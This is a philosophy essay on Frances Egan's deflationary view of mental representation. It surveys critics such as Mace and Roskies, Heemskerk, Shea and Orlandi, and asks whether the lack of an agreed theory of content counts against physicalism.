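Egan accepts that physical relations do not determine exact contents, and concludes that the sciences of the mind don't need them to. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises her 2025 book in three claims. First, treating a brain state as a representation doesn't require any special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, a state's content isn't essential to it, so a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none. Third, people always attribute content for some practical purpose. She calls this attribution a gloss, an informal description of something that isn't itself about anything.

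Egan's simplest example is a machine that adds. Engineers pair its physical states with numbers so that when it is in the states paired with 2 and 3, it moves into the state paired with 5. The pairing describes how the machine's states cause one another. Egan calls these numbers the states' mathematical content, and sees little point in asking whether the machine really represents them. A theory of vision similarly describes a mechanism that takes in light intensities at points in an image and produces the rate at which intensity changes across it. The theory also includes facts about the surroundings, such as the fact that sharp changes in intensity usually occur at the edges of objects. Together, the mechanism and these facts explain how an animal gets about without bumping into things, and Egan treats the claim that the mechanism represents edges as a gloss on that explanation.

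The gloss is useful because it connects the mathematics to the questions people start with, such as how an animal sees where things are. It also separates a mechanism's accurate responses from its mistakes. Early in an investigation, it can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has yet described.

On this view, the old disputes don't have a single answer. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, says that a theorist who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment may say that its state means "fly", while one who wants to explain its visual system may prefer "small dark moving thing". Theorists usually say that a state represents a cat rather than a cat-like pattern on the retina because they want to explain how an animal deals with its surroundings. They say "fly" rather than "fly stage" because ordinary language has a word for flies. Similarly, anyone who wants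 to explain why the horse-keeper fetches a saddle would naturally gloss her state as "horse", and on that gloss she was wrong about the cow.

But people give glosses for a purpose, and purposes have content. If the content of the horse-keeper's belief depends on a scientist's aims, we can ask what gives those aims their content. One reader of Egan's summary similarly objected that scientists begin with an ability they have already described as seeing or catching prey, so content comes first. Egan replied that what a theory explains may involve content even though the explanation doesn't. This answers the reader's point about explanation, but it leaves open what makes it true that the scientist has one aim and not another.

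Critics have also attacked the distinction between theory and gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists can't find the relevant brain states without assigning content to them. Researchers look for activity that correlates with something they are varying, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. They may then decide that the timing of the impulses matters rather than their rate, or that a group of cells matters rather than a single one. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the cue and its causal relation to the activity belong to the theory and help to determine content, but aren't themselves content. A provisional attribution can guide a discovery without being part of what is discovered. That seems right, though the theory still includes nearly everything a causal theorist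 would call representation, without using that term.

The mathematical content that Egan keeps may be open to challenge too. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that computation and content may be more closely linked than she allows. Heemskerk notes that more than one mathematical function can describe the same neural activity. If indeterminacy is a reason to treat content as a gloss, it might be a reason to treat the computation as one too. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that views like Egan's either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into ordinary realism or the denial of representations. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* endorses the second outcome and argues that if Egan's kind of view is right, some thinking has no content, as Hutto and Myin hold.

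Egan also applies her view to beliefs. She thinks people use sentences to specify beliefs as they use numbers to specify temperatures, without supposing that heat is made of numbers. Oscar's belief about water and his twin's belief about XYZ could be the same inner state under two descriptions, just as 212°F and 100°C are the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that both numbers pick out the boiling point of water, whereas the two descriptions of the belief concern different substances. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, adds that choosing a temperature scale is far more arbitrary than choosing which belief to attribute to someone. A realist will ask why "she believes it is raining" picks out the state that makes her take an umbrella, and an obvious answer is that the state represents rain.

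### Whether content explains success and failure

Orlandi's question raises the main argument for realism, the view that brain states have contents regardless of anyone's purposes. When the horse-keeper acts on her belief that there is a horse, she gets her ride only if the belief is true. Shea holds that correct representation explains such success and misrepresentation explains failure. Piccinini and Rupert also count content among the causes of behaviour. Egan charges that Shea's account has a pragmatic element he hasn't noticed, and that it leaves content with nothing to explain. Shea defends his view against both charges in *Representation in Cognitive Science* and in later replies to reviewers.

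The second charge is harder to answer. A full physical description of the horse-keeper, the cow and the field would already explain why she came back without a ride. Shea's side can reply that this description would miss a pattern. When she succeeded with horses at the gate, on the hill and in the stable, her state occurred each time with a horse present. But Egan includes such regular connections in the theory proper. The two sides then disagree about whether a connection that explains success counts as content, or needs a gloss before it can be true or false.

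Heemskerk accepts Egan's view that content belongs to a theory only if scientists use it to tell one kind of state from another, and only if a natural relation determines it. He argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets both conditions.

Chang and Tsao marked landmarks such as the hairline and the corners of the eyes on pictures of 200 faces, and worked out which combinations of features varied most from one face to another. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the colour and texture of the skin. They found that a cell in the face-recognition system responds by taking a dot product, which means it multiplies each of the face's numbers by one of the cell's own weights and adds up the results. Suppose a face had only two numbers, 3 for the distance between the eyes and 2 for the brightness of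 the skin. A cell with weights of 1 and 0 would give 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, and a cell with weights of 0 and 1 would give 2.

Both kinds of cell compute the same function, so Heemskerk concludes that they differ in what they represent, with one kind representing shape and the other appearance. Egan could answer that the cells have different weights, which is a mathematical difference. Heemskerk replies that the numbers are arbitrary until someone says which features of a face they correspond to. This is true, but that correspondence is a regular connection between cells and faces, and Egan already allows such connections into the theory.

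Heemskerk's second condition leads to a more useful idea, that a state's content is limited to what the animal's senses can detect and the rest of its brain can decode. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's interests. It matters because scientists can often get more information from a brain cell than the rest of the brain can. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells it connects to can't register anything above 50. An experimenter with an electrode could tell the colours apart, but the animal couldn't. Chang and Tsao used recordings from about 200 cells to reconstruct the faces the macaques saw, but they could only suppose that the macaques' brains do something similar.

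Heemskerk concludes that these cells represent a technically defined kind of shape, and that calling them representations of faces is a gloss. If content is likewise limited to what the horse-keeper's eyes and brain could extract from the light in the dark field, her visual state would represent a certain dim outline. The cow did have that outline, so the limit makes content more definite without showing that she was mistaken. Heemskerk restricts his claim to early sensory states and leaves concepts such as "horse" to a later account.

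Some indeterminacy remains on his view, but he thinks it is harmless. Ramsey likewise holds that we should expect some. A theorist who agreed could say that the frog's state represents, roughly, small, dark, edible flying things, and that nothing in the frog or its history makes the content more exact. Orlandi points out that this would be far from having no content. Some descriptions of the frog's state would still be better than others, even if more than one were acceptable.

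### What five decades without an agreed theory show

Aizawa (2025), in *CfP for a Symposium on Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, writes that no naturalistic theory of content has won wide acceptance since Stampe's 1977 paper, and that some philosophers think the project is doomed. Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, find a "marked lack of agreement" even about what the word "representation" means in psychology, neuroscience and the study of AI.

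Piccinini wrote his blog post after colleagues told him that people at Rutgers University, where Fodor had taught, regarded psychosemantics as a failure. He was more optimistic. Egan and Aizawa, who had been part of the conversation, replied that small changes to the existing theories would not make the project succeed, though they hadn't called it hopeless. Aizawa could think of no major advance since 1993.

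One reading is that the work is unfinished. Thomson argues that Dretske's central idea remains sound, and that philosophers have had to rely on imagination because neuroscience offered so little guidance. Experimenters measure the information in brain cells every day because it helps them explain what the cells do. Information may be necessary for content but not sufficient. Ryder adds that teleosemantics has kept developing, and another contributor remarks that nearly all philosophical theories fail by the standard people apply to this one. Roche and Sober have also made negative progress, with evidence that probabilities alone can't solve both the disjunction and distality problems. But it is hard to see which experiment would resolve the problems of Quine's rabbit parts and Kripke's quus, since they don't arise from missing data.

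A second reading is that the failure is evidence against physicalism, because if content were physical, someone should have found the physical relation that fixes it by now. A contributor to the discussion reports that the philosopher William Lycan considers this the best argument for dualism, the view that minds are not physical, and that he describes reductive psychosemantics as "in terrible shape and not getting better".

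How much the lack of an agreed theory of content counts against physicalism depends on how likely such a theory would be by now if physicalism were true. Suppose someone is 70% confident of physicalism, and thinks there was an 80% chance of having no agreed theory by now if physicalism is true and a 99% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the lack of a theory should lower their confidence to 0.56/0.857, or about 65%. It would fall much further only if they had expected physicalists to succeed quickly. That expectation seems too hopeful, since philosophers have no agreed theory of causation or knowledge either. The contributor who mentioned Lycan calls the argument "something and not nothing", which is about right. Dualists would also need to explain why a thought means "horse" and not "horse or cow", and saying that the thought isn't physical doesn't explain this.

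Physicalism doesn't require a short formula for content, because the physical facts could fix every content even if no one could ever state the rule. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, goes further and argues that because the sciences consider only causal relations from the start, their failure to find relations of meaning gives no reason to think that meaning is less real than causation. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, responds that causation and meaning can't be separated so sharply in everyday life. When people say that the horse-keeper fetched a saddle because she thought she saw a horse, they give a cause and also judge whether she acted reasonably.

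A third explanation for the theories' failure is that they were trying to explain something more exact than any brain contains. Weisberg suggests that people may have only "schmontent", something vaguer that is good enough for predicting what others will do. Another contributor would drop the assumption that brain states refer to things as precisely as dictionary words are supposed to.

On this reading, a belief can still be definitely false if every content that remains possible would make it false. Egan's warning that a state without definite truth conditions can't be definitely false therefore doesn't rule out false belief altogether. If a frog snaps at an experimenter's hand, it has made a mistake whether its state means fly, food or small dark moving thing. Only cases like the pellet are unsettled. Similarly, the horse-keeper is mistaken whether "horse" means horse, horse stage or undetached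 horse part, because the field contained none of them. Her belief would stop being definitely false only if "horse or cow on a dark night" were also a possible meaning. So a causal theory could explain error without solving Quine's problem, but it would have to solve the disjunction problem.
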